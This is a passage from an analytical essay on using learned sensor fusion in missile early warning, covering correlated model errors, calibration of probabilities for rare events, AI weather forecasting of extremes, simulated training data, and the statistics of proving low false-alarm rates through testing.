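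They also tested BEVFusion with both sensors running but some of the data damaged. The composite scores below compare with 0.70 for clean data.

| Damage | Mildest level | Most severe level |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer LiDAR beams | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Camera fog | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Motion blur | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Sensors misaligned in space | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Sensors misaligned in time | 0.63 | 0.47 |

If the fog was only in the images, as the label suggests, the system would have done better without cameras. A damaged sensor is harder to notice than a missing one because it keeps sending data in the expected format, and the shared network mixes that data with the good data. These scores don't separate false detections from missed objects, so we can't tell from them whether a similar fault in a warning system would more often cause a false alarm or hide a real missile.

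Training helps to a limited extent. The variant whose score barely fell without cameras still scored only 0.24 without LiDAR. UniBEV did better without LiDAR, but slightly worse than BEVFusion when both sensors worked.

Other tests suggest that fusion handles degraded data from one sensor much better than degraded data from both. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that scored 86 out of 100 on clean data. Random noise in either the camera or the LiDAR lowered the score to about 81, while simulated snow, which affects both sensors, lowered it to 35. Small networks that repaired the features before fusion raised the snow score to 55. They also list another design, RoboFusion, that reportedly lost only about three points to snow, though they caution that published results use different test conditions. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested six fusion detectors and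 found that a camera failure or an incomplete LiDAR signal had little effect, but that failures across sensors and misalignment had a large effect.

Those results are encouraging about random faults in one satellite or one radar, but less so about faults with a common cause, which were already the main weakness of combining sensors by rule.

### New ways for errors to be shared

Any sensors can share a power supply or be misled by the same environment. Learned fusion also makes them share software, including the network itself. If the shared layers have learned to mistake some harmless pattern for a missile, having two working sensors can't correct the error. Running each sensor's data through the model separately wouldn't produce two independent results either. In the variant that Essl and colleagues built, camera and LiDAR features pass through the same network even when only one sensor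 is available.

Training data is another common cause. Suppose engineers train a missile-warning model on simulated attacks and on a list of harmless things that could resemble one. An object missing from the list is new to every part of the model. A second model won't fill the gap if its engineers use the same simulator. Errors can be correlated even when models have different inputs. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained eight models to predict house prices from the same dataset, leaving a different input variable out of each, and found moderate to strong correlations between the models' errors.

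Before fusion, the system also has to align the readings in time and position. Satellites and radars detect the same missile minutes apart and from different directions, so even a small timing error could pair a radar track with the wrong launch. In tests by Essl and colleagues, the most severe misalignments cut the score by about a third or more, although each sensor's data was intact. In missile warning, misalignment could make two unrelated readings seem to confirm each other, as happened in March 1980, when a computer matched a simulated target to a real object.

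Finally, an update to a shared model can change the assessment at every command post at once. In June 1980, the posts' screens conflicted, which helped expose the faulty chip. A faulty model update would probably make every screen show the same plausible attack, so staff comparing screens over the voice line would find that they matched, which would seem to confirm the attack.

The United States is already building more of its processing around a common system called FORGE. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* describes a need to gather data from old and new satellites and ground sensors, then fuse it quickly. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone* reports that the command has accepted FORGE's second software delivery for operational use. A common ground system makes it much easier to install a single learned model, though it doesn't require one.

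### Whether separately built models fail separately

One response is to have several models assess the data and compare their answers. This helps, but less than one might hope, because the models can make the same mistakes, as independently written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used a driving simulator to test two ways of adding variety. One system fed images from five cameras into the same detection model. The other fed images from one camera into five different models. They counted how often every version failed, either by missing an object or by reporting one that wasn't there.

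| System | Objects that every version got wrong |
|---|---|
| One camera, one model | 19.4% |
| Five cameras, one model | 9.7% |
| One camera, five models | 4.4% |

Using different models therefore added more variety than using different viewpoints. But even if each version had been wrong on 40 percent of objects, five independent versions would all have been wrong on only 1 percent. Models with similar designs helped least. Two models from the YOLO family were both wrong on about 16 percent of objects, compared with 7 percent for the best pair of dissimilar models.

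The experiment probably understates the value of different sensors, because its five cameras were of the same type and within 1.2 metres of each other, while a satellite and a radar differ far more. The experiment also doesn't show that using one sensor with five models is safe, since glare on the single camera could mislead all five models.

Making models fail independently is difficult. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors of even the most diverse networks it tested. Training them to be more independent didn't bring their performance close to that of independent systems. If two channels each had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and their false alarms were correlated that strongly, both would fire falsely together about 600 times as often as independent channels would.

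Different models make the same errors partly because of the data. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of network to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. All five got the same 823 images wrong, when chance alone would have produced zero to three such images. Six experienced dermatologists who examined a selection were right on 30 percent of the difficult images and 66 percent of the images that every network had classified correctly. Some of the difficult images were blurred. Another model or a human can't easily recover information that the sensor never captured, which is a good reason to add a different type of sensor instead of another model.

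Researchers have studied correlated errors most extensively in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A comparison of 349 models showed the same pattern.

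Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 130 models and a measure of similarity that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They grouped models by ability, compared those from different developers within each group, and found that mistakes were more similar in the more capable groups. In a preliminary analysis of the cause, they found that harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models further trained to follow instructions.

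Shared mistakes limit how much voting can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer for 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3 percent right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. How often models fail together also depends on the subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models tested failed together on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, but on none of 130 graduate-level science questions.

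The 60 percent figure doesn't apply to missile warning, because an alarm has only two possible outputs, so two models that are both wrong necessarily agree. The relevant question is how often they are wrong about the same event. Goel and colleagues' measure takes this into account, so their result is more relevant. But language models learn from much of the same public text, while a satellite model and a radar model would learn from different physical signals.

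The problem may well also be worse in missile warning, because models would have far fewer real examples and might all depend on the same few simulators. On balance, the pattern seems likely to carry over to models that interpret the same sensor, though the size of the effect may be very different. If the pattern does carry over, improving each model would reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

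### What the Pentagon has asked for

In September 2026, the Pentagon requested software that would do much more than filter data from one kind of sensor, and would issue "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds. The project is called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. Peck reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, wants it to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone".

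Such a tool is needed because existing software has trouble distinguishing objects that are close together, and a shortage of interceptors forces commanders to choose quickly which missiles to shoot at. The request covers space and missile threats in general, so the Pentagon would not necessarily use the tool to decide whether the United States is under nuclear attack.

If it did, the choice of inputs would matter. The software is to combine sensor data with intelligence reports, so a crisis could take the place of a second sensor. That could also happen under NORAD's Cold War rule, but here it would happen within a single score. A president who then allowed for the crisis would be counting it twice, and couldn't tell unless the alert also listed the evidence behind the score.

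### Whether fusion erodes dual phenomenology

China now has both large warning radars and infrared satellites, so it has the equipment to require two types of evidence before launching. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that China's interest in sensor fusion could undermine such a requirement.

In one Chinese study, Xue Guibin and colleagues, who are associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang, designed a system that fuses sensor data to make missile recognition faster and more automatic. Studies by Li Changxi and colleagues (2017) and Lin Han and colleagues (2018) present models that combine a missile's characteristics from several sensors into one output. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to distinguish real alarms from false ones without slowing the response.

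Dual phenomenology requires officers to know where each piece of evidence came from. Richter and Tom argue that a fused verdict can make it hard to trace a detection to a particular type of sensor. Officers under extreme time pressure may then rely on a high-confidence fused verdict instead of checking whether two physically different systems agree. Richter and Tom acknowledge the benefits of fusion, including less noise, faster detection and tolerance of a failed sensor. In their view, dual phenomenology deliberately gives up some of these benefits in return for a second, distinct way of identifying an attack.

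The argument is strongest against systems that combine raw data or features and show officers only the result. It is weaker against systems that combine verdicts, because those can keep each sensor's verdict. Even with a model that blends everything, a country can keep its older displays and run a separate assessment chain for each type of sensor. The danger is that it will treat the fused score as a replacement for the second sensor.

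It is much less certain that China has done this. Richter and Tom say that fusing data doesn't by itself mean China lacks a dual-phenomenology rule, and that the secrecy of its warning system makes confident judgments difficult. They list signs of such a rule: fused results that serve only as advice, separate algorithms for each type of sensor, and more discussion of false alarms among political leaders. They found few of these in Chinese journals.

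Richter and Tom did find Chinese concern about false alarms. A writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the incidents of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation, and researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied the causes of false alarms in infrared satellites. But Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI, whose writers worried mainly about missing real events. They also note that a Rocket Force research official won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

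This evidence shows that Chinese researchers value speed and are interested in fusion. It reveals little about launch procedures, which a military would have good reason to keep out of its journals, and the published models may never have gone into service. Richter and Tom write in their summary that China "likely lacks" dual-phenomenology safeguards, which seems a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

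## What a model's probability means for an event it has hardly seen

If officers receive one fused score instead of a separate result from each sensor, they need to know what the number means. A score of 97 percent on an attack alert means that 97 out of 100 such alerts would be real, but only if the model is *calibrated*, that is, if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Forecasters can check this for rain because it rains often, but missile attacks are too rare to check directly, so the evidence has to come from other rare events.

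### How to measure calibration

To measure calibration, testers run a model on cases with known outcomes and sort the cases by score into bins, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent. For each bin, they compare the average score with the share of cases in which the event occurred. A *reliability diagram* plots these two values against each other. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point lies on the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two values, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

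Expected calibration error weights each bin by the number of cases in it, so it can hide large errors when events are rare. Suppose a model scores a million observations, one of which contains a real event. It gives ten observations, including the one with the real event, a score of 0.97 and the rest a score near zero. The model's alarms are real 10 percent of the time instead of 97 percent. But the top bin contains only ten of the million cases, so the expected calibration error is 0.87 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.000009, which looks almost perfect.

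Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's score and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0. Lower is better. This model gets about 0.0000085. A useless model that gives every observation a score of one in a million gets 0.000001, which is a better Brier score, even though this model narrowed a million observations down to ten.

The *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.87 in this example. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) suggests that this measure may be useful for safety, but warns that it is unreliable when bins contain few cases. *Socrates Loss* (2026), which proposes a way to train better-calibrated models, leaves it out for much the same reason. One real event in ten alarms is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 45 percent, which rules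 out 97 percent but leaves the right figure uncertain.

*EVEREST* (2026) presents a neural network that forecasts strong solar flares up to 72 hours ahead. Its calibration error was 0.0097 on 71,625 periods without a flare and 0.4236 on 104 periods with one. The second figure is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it seems, because even a perfectly calibrated model would give some flares a low probability in advance.

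The first number, which the paper calls excellent, may be worse than it looks, because an error of one percentage point is large when the base rate is about 0.15 percent. Under the usual formula, the error for flare-free periods is the model's average score, so the scores for those periods add up to about 695 expected flares. The 104 periods with a flare add another 60. In total, the model forecast about 755 periods with flares, roughly seven times as many as occurred.

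### Scores from balanced training data

Because a model can be almost perfectly accurate by never predicting a rare event, engineers often balance the training data. They may discard most of the event-free examples, add artificial events, or give errors on real events more weight. This helps the model learn to distinguish events from background noise, but it changes what the scores mean, because the model learns as if events made up half of all observations. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that discarding event-free examples systematically distorts the probabilities and that engineers have to correct them afterwards.

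The correction follows from Bayes' rule. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits it to Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002):

corrected odds = model's odds × (true prior odds ÷ training prior odds)

The prior odds are the odds before any reading, which are 1 to 1 in a half-and-half training set. A score of 0.99 from a model trained on that set means odds of 99 to 1. If the true rate is one in a million, the prior odds are actually 1 to 999,999, and multiplying 99 by 1/999,999 gives odds of about 1 to 10,000. The table below gives more examples, including a crisis in which attacks are 100 times more likely.

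| Score after half-and-half training | Chance of a real event if the true rate is 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 111,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.999999 | 50% | 99% |

A screen that rounds to whole percentages would show 100 percent for both of the last two rows, even though the chance of a real event in calm times is 1 percent for one and 50 percent for the other.

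With balanced training, the model's odds estimate the likelihood ratio, which is useful and doesn't depend on the base rate. But it is misleading to read those odds as the chance that an attack is happening.

The correction assumes that the events and the background look the same in training as in real life, and that only their proportions differ. Discarding event-free examples at random meets this condition, but adding artificial events may not. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) examines the damage to calibration from SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial events by blending real ones.

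Models can also misjudge rare events when nobody has altered the proportion of events in the data. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) warned that logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events. They studied data on events such as wars, where non-events are dozens to thousands of times more common. Their corrections changed some estimates of risk by as much as the effects other researchers had reported.

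*Bias Adjustment for Rare Events Logistic Regression in R*, on R-bloggers, gives a formula for a simple case. The estimated log odds of a rare event are too low by about 0.5 divided by the number of events in the data. This makes the estimated odds about 2.5 percent too low with 20 events and about 22 percent too low with two.

The bias therefore depends on the number of events, not on how rare they are. Allison (2012) notes in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem but 2,000 events in 100,000 cases are plenty, although the rate is 2% in both. This bias is tiny compared with the 10,000-fold errors that uncorrected balancing can cause. But with no events, as in missile warning, the formula divides by zero.

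King and Zeng also discussed balancing as a way to save work. Researchers can collect data on every war but only a random sample of peaceful years, because extra peaceful years add little information. *Rare Events* describes their two corrections, adjusting the model's constant term or weighting the observations. The first has the same effect as the odds correction above.

A model's probability for a rare event may be too high or too low, so an officer can't assume the error runs in one direction and adjust for it. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* reports Wallace and Dahabreh's finding that models systematically underestimate the probability of the rarer outcome even when overall calibration looks good. But *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that greater imbalance between common and rare outcomes inflates predicted probabilities. The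 two results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2025 theory covers models that have very many inputs for the amount of data and that engineers have adjusted to favour the rare class.

### Calibration under changed conditions

Neural networks' reputation for overconfidence comes largely from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which reported that calibration had worsened even as networks made fewer mistakes. Guo and colleagues also found a simple remedy called *temperature scaling*. For a yes-or-no model, this means dividing the logarithm of the odds by a single number, which engineers choose using data held out of training. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a score of 99 percent into 91 percent.

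The remedy works for data similar to the data used to choose that number. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of methods under changed conditions, and research from that period generally found that calibration worsened as conditions moved further from those in training.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer image models were underconfident on familiar kinds of images, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094, and recalibrating it with temperature scaling cut the error to 0.016. But on badly corrupted images, recalibration could increase the error. For another model, EVA, it added 0.034 at the most severe level of corruption.

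This is probably because unfamiliar conditions make a model more confident relative to its accuracy. An underconfident model can become somewhat more confident without becoming overconfident, but recalibration removes that margin. Recalibrating a missile-warning model on test launches might therefore make it worse in a real attack, which could differ from a test in many ways.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under realistic changes, such as scans from a different machine. Models adapted from large, generally trained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and averaging several models also helped. For single models, adding a few unrelated images to the recalibration data helped most. Improving calibration under changed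 conditions often worsened it under familiar ones.

These studies show that engineers can improve calibration considerably. But their tests measure the average gap across thousands of cases, mostly of common things, so they are little help in judging the highest scores for a very rare event. *CalArena* (2026) explains that engineers can recalibrate any finished model, but they need a separate set of cases with known outcomes. For missile attacks, that set would contain no real events.

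### Calibration in the tail

An alarm depends on the extreme end of the model's predictions, so it makes sense to test that end separately. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to do this for forecasts of a quantity, such as rainfall, using two checks above a high threshold.

The first is how often the quantity exceeds the threshold. The *occurrence ratio* is the number of times it exceeded the threshold divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities that it would. If forecasters gave each of 1,000 days a 1 percent chance of heavy rain, they expected 10 days of heavy rain. If there were 20, the ratio is 2, and the forecast probabilities were half as high as they should have been.

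The second check is how far the quantity exceeds the threshold when it does. For example, half of the excesses should be larger than the forecast's median excess. A forecast is *tail calibrated* if both checks approach perfect agreement as the threshold rises.

Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee calibration in the tail, because errors that cancel out across all cases may not cancel out there. Average accuracy scores don't help much either. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that, for any score of the standard type, some forecast has the wrong tail but scores almost as well as the true distribution. Allen and colleagues showed that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem.

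They also tested two mathematical curves for correcting 81,548 rain forecasts from 112 European weather stations. One curve was about 1 percent more accurate on average, but it was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain, where the other was much better calibrated. Someone choosing by average accuracy would have picked the curve that was worse for warnings. The highest threshold tested, 15 millimetres, was roughly a one-in-200 event, so the test did not cover anything close to one in a million.

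### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

The second curve came from *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events more extreme than any in the data. Its central result is that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which readings exceed a high level u follow roughly the same formula, the generalized Pareto distribution. If a reading exceeds u, the chance that it does so by more than x is approximately

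(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very extreme readings remain possible. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ) and the tail shrinks exponentially. If ξ is negative, the readings have a fixed upper limit.

Engineers could apply this to a warning system's event-free readings, which are plentiful, to estimate how often noise would cross the alarm threshold. If 1 in 1,000 event-free scores exceeds u, σ is 1, and the alarm threshold is 6 points above u, the estimate depends heavily on the shape.

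| Shape ξ | False alarms per million event-free observations |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 19 |

With 100 scores above u, the 95 percent margin of error for ξ is typically about plus or minus 0.2. An engineer who estimates ξ at zero therefore could not rule out any row of this table, even after 100,000 observations.

The theory also requires a distribution regular enough for the formula to apply, and a u high enough for the approximation to be good but low enough to leave some data above it. Most importantly, future extremes have to come from the same process as past ones. If the data contain only ordinary noise, the fitted curve gives no information about a rare alignment of the Sun and a satellite like the one in 1983. The theory can't be used to estimate the chance of a missile attack either, because an attack is somebody's decision and not an unusually large amount of something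 that happens every day.

### Weather models and unprecedented storms

AI weather forecasting is the best-measured test of whether a learned model can predict events outside its training data. Many AI weather models learn mainly from ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather, and researchers can check their forecasts against what happened.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this with the model FourCastNet. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They trained some versions of the model on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For others, they removed every moment with very low air pressure anywhere in the tropics, which eliminated nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a third set, used as a control, they removed the same amount of other data.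 They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest category.

The models with full data predicted these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The control models did too, even with less data, so a lack of data does not explain why the models trained without strong storms failed. Those models forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm), while Category 5 storms in the data go below 970. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in training, these models predicted that it would weaken.

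For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the model trained without strong storms produced 255 forecasts with slightly different starting points and settings, and none came close to the real storm. A forecaster would have seen them broadly agree on a moderate hurricane, with no sign that they were unreliable. The model's overall accuracy on global weather was about the same as that of the other models, so standard tests wouldn't have exposed the problem.

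Sun and colleagues also trained models without strong storms from just one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These models could still predict some of the strong storms in that region, apparently by learning from the other ocean. The training data always included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help, probably because they work differently. Training on events with similar physics seems to matter more than training on equally extreme values.

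### Record heat, and the newer models

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) ran a broader test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, without removing any data. They looked for moments in 2020 when heat, cold or wind at a location broke the 1979 to 2017 record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring locations.

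The AI models mostly beat HRES, the leading physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, across all weather, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking weather at nearly every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near it. They also tended to be wrong about the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data.

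Testing only on events that turned out to be extreme can reward a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared cases in which the forecasts themselves exceeded the record, and HRES still performed better when they counted false alarms as well as misses.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) supersedes part of this result and argues that the comparison was unfair. The AI models compared produce a single forecast and are trained to minimize squared error, which pushes the forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30 percent chance of 40 degrees and a 70 percent chance of 34, the forecast that minimizes the expected squared error is 35.8, even if the model has judged the chance of extreme heat perfectly. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the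 weather, which may include the extreme.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared two AI models that produce many possible forecasts with the European Centre's own set of 50 physics-based forecasts, on heat over land in 2022. The table shows the results for record heat. The ratio is for forecasts three days ahead, and the misses are for forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

| Forecast | Occurrence ratio | Records hotter than every forecast in the set |
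|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Physics-based | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based with statistical correction | 0.72 | 9–16% |

The physics-based forecasts gave record heat too low a probability, and the statistical correction raised it too far. The AI models' probabilities were nearly right. This is strong evidence that a learned model can give well-calibrated probabilities for extreme events, at least for heat.

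This result calls for caution because Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable, and the result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. The two standard reconstructions of the weather contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022 but had only 317,268 in common. The AI models lost much of their lead when checked against ERA5, and the physics-based forecasts did better at some times of day. The AI models were ahead again when checked against weather stations, but about half of the record temperatures were still higher than every forecast in the set.

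A heat record is unprecedented only for its place and month. A record July afternoon in London would be unremarkable in Madrid, so the models had probably learned from similar heat elsewhere. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that models can transfer what they learn between oceans. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out problems beyond the range of the training data.

Storms remain harder. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested recent AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm locations better than the physics-based forecasts for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, and the spread of its forecasts was not well calibrated. A model can be reliable for one kind of extreme and unreliable for another, so engineers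 can't assume that test results for one kind apply to the others.

Missile warning is even harder because a model would have no real attacks to learn from, like the versions of FourCastNet trained without strong storms.

### What simulated attacks can supply

The obvious remedy is to simulate the missing events. Sun and colleagues think physics-based models are a more promising source of storms for training data than generative AI. Nobody has shown that generative AI can produce realistic extremes beyond its own training data. Zhang and colleagues also recommend adding simulated extremes.

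In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) describe a method for simulating rare storms. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a weather model to search for small changes to the starting conditions that would turn it west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They found similar storms starting from four other hurricanes.

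Missile engineers can do something similar. The laws of motion determine a missile's path, and test launches show what its motor looks like to a satellite, so a simulator can produce realistic readings for hundreds of missiles flying towards North America, in combinations that no test has included. Engineers can train a model on these readings, which should teach it what many attacks would look like, and can check whether it would detect them.

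A simulator can't supply the base rate. If engineers simulate a million attacks, the model has a million examples but still no information about how often attacks happen. Any probability of attack it produces depends on a base rate that somebody chose, perhaps without realizing it, by deciding how many simulated attacks to train it on.

Simulated attacks also reflect what their designers expect. Unlike a hurricane, an attacker might deliberately defy those expectations by using decoys, blinding a satellite first or launching fewer missiles. If the designers shared Stanislav Petrov's belief that nobody starts a war with five missiles, a model trained on their simulations would learn the same assumption.

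If every attack in the training data comes from a simulator and every quiet period comes from real sensors, the model can learn to tell them apart by some quirk of the simulator, such as noise that is slightly too regular. It would do almost perfectly in any test that used the same simulator, but it might miss a real attack. It might also mistake an exercise for an attack. Such a model would probably have given a very high score to the test scenario that reached NORAD's screens in November 1979, because the scenario would have looked just like the attacks in its training data. The odds correction wouldn't help, because it works only if real attacks look like the ones in training.

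Engineers can reduce this risk by using several different simulators, adding real sensor noise to the simulated attacks and including simulated quiet periods. They can also use data from real missiles for part of the task, since the satellites routinely detect launches that are not attacks. These launches are common enough to check whether a model's probability that an object is a missile matches how often such objects turn out to be missiles. Officers could then have a tested probability that an object is a missile and an estimate of where it is going. The probability that the launch is an attack would still depend on an assumed base rate, which the display could show separately so that officers can question it.

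## How much testing would show that false alarms are rare enough

Testing for missed attacks requires attacks, but engineers can test for false alarms by running the system when there are none. A year without a false alarm would be encouraging for a new fusion model, but how much it proves depends on how rare false alarms need to be. Suppose again that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year. Even if the system raised only one serious false alarm a century, about 9 percent of its alarms would be real, so one a century is a fairly modest target.

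### The rule of three

If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of having none in T years is e^(−rT). By convention, testers rule out any rate that would make their result less than 5 percent likely. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95 percent upper bound, is therefore

r = 3 ÷ T

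This is the *rule of three*.

| Years without a false alarm | 95 percent upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year |
| 10 | 1 in about 3 years |
| 300 | 1 in 100 years |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 years |

Showing that a system raises fewer than one false alarm a century thus takes about 300 years of testing without one. A single false alarm during the test would raise the requirement to about 474 years. A system that averages one false alarm every 200 years meets the standard but has only a 22 percent chance of passing the 300-year test.

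Measuring the rate takes even longer than setting an upper bound on it. A formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, implies that testers need to see about 15 failures to estimate a rate to within 50 percent. At one false alarm a century, that would take around 1,500 years.

Testing works much better when failures are common. A new system could show that it beats NORAD's 1979 rate of two false threat assessments a year by running for a year and a half without one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found the same pattern in safety tests of AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, that result is about 14 times more likely if its true rate of harmful answers is 0.5 percent than if it is 1 percent. But the result is only 1.3 times more likely if the rate is 0.05 percent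 than if it is 0.1 percent. By the same reasoning, ten quiet years are hardly any evidence that a warning system raises one false alarm every two centuries rather than one every century.

### Why a hundred sites are not a hundred tests

Running a model at 100 sites for three years provides only three years of evidence if all the sites receive the same satellite data, because identical copies of a model produce the same output from the same input. Counting the test as 300 site-years would be reasonable if the only concern were parts that wear out separately at each site.

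Testing many sites, each with its own sensors, provides more evidence. If a hundred sites run for three years without a false alarm, the upper bound on false alarms from purely local causes is one per site per century. For causes that affect every site, such as a faulty update or an unusual alignment of the Sun, the test has still lasted only three years, and the bound is one a year. Even for local causes, the gain disappears if every site sends its alarms to the same command post, because a hundred sites that each raise one false alarm a century would together send the officers there about one a year.

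Tests at one site can also depend on each other, since successive observations share the same weather, season and equipment. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related tests can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlations can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that when other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor may even become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate. This is probably because a poor system would also produce long quiet runs if its failures came in rare clusters.

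### The limits of testing software

Two papers from 1993 made the general case that testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft computer that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the expected wait for one failure is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

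That requirement is more than 10,000 times as strict as one false alarm a century. But aircraft fly in large fleets, so evidence about them builds up quickly once they are in service. A country has one missile warning system, so it collects only one year of operating data each year.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later fixes improve the system less.

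Adding a second channel doesn't remove the need for this testing unless someone can show that the channels fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably still not reveal it. Similarly, showing that a common cause produces fewer than one joint false alarm a century in warning sensors would take the same 300 years without one.

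Littlewood and Strigini also argued that someone who knows only that a system has run for ten years without failing should give it just an even chance of running for another ten. To be much more confident, that person would need evidence from outside the test.

### Evidence from outside the test

Confidence in a system could also come from its design. Engineers trust a bridge before it opens because they understand the theory behind it and have built many similar ones. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this kind of argument for software but found that it supports only modest claims. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is 11 in 12. The argument also requires the new product to resemble the old ones, which would be hard to argue for the first learned model to fuse missile-warning sensors.

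*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines such evidence with test results. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that assessors state only the beliefs they can justify. They then calculate with the least favourable set of detailed beliefs that fits those statements.

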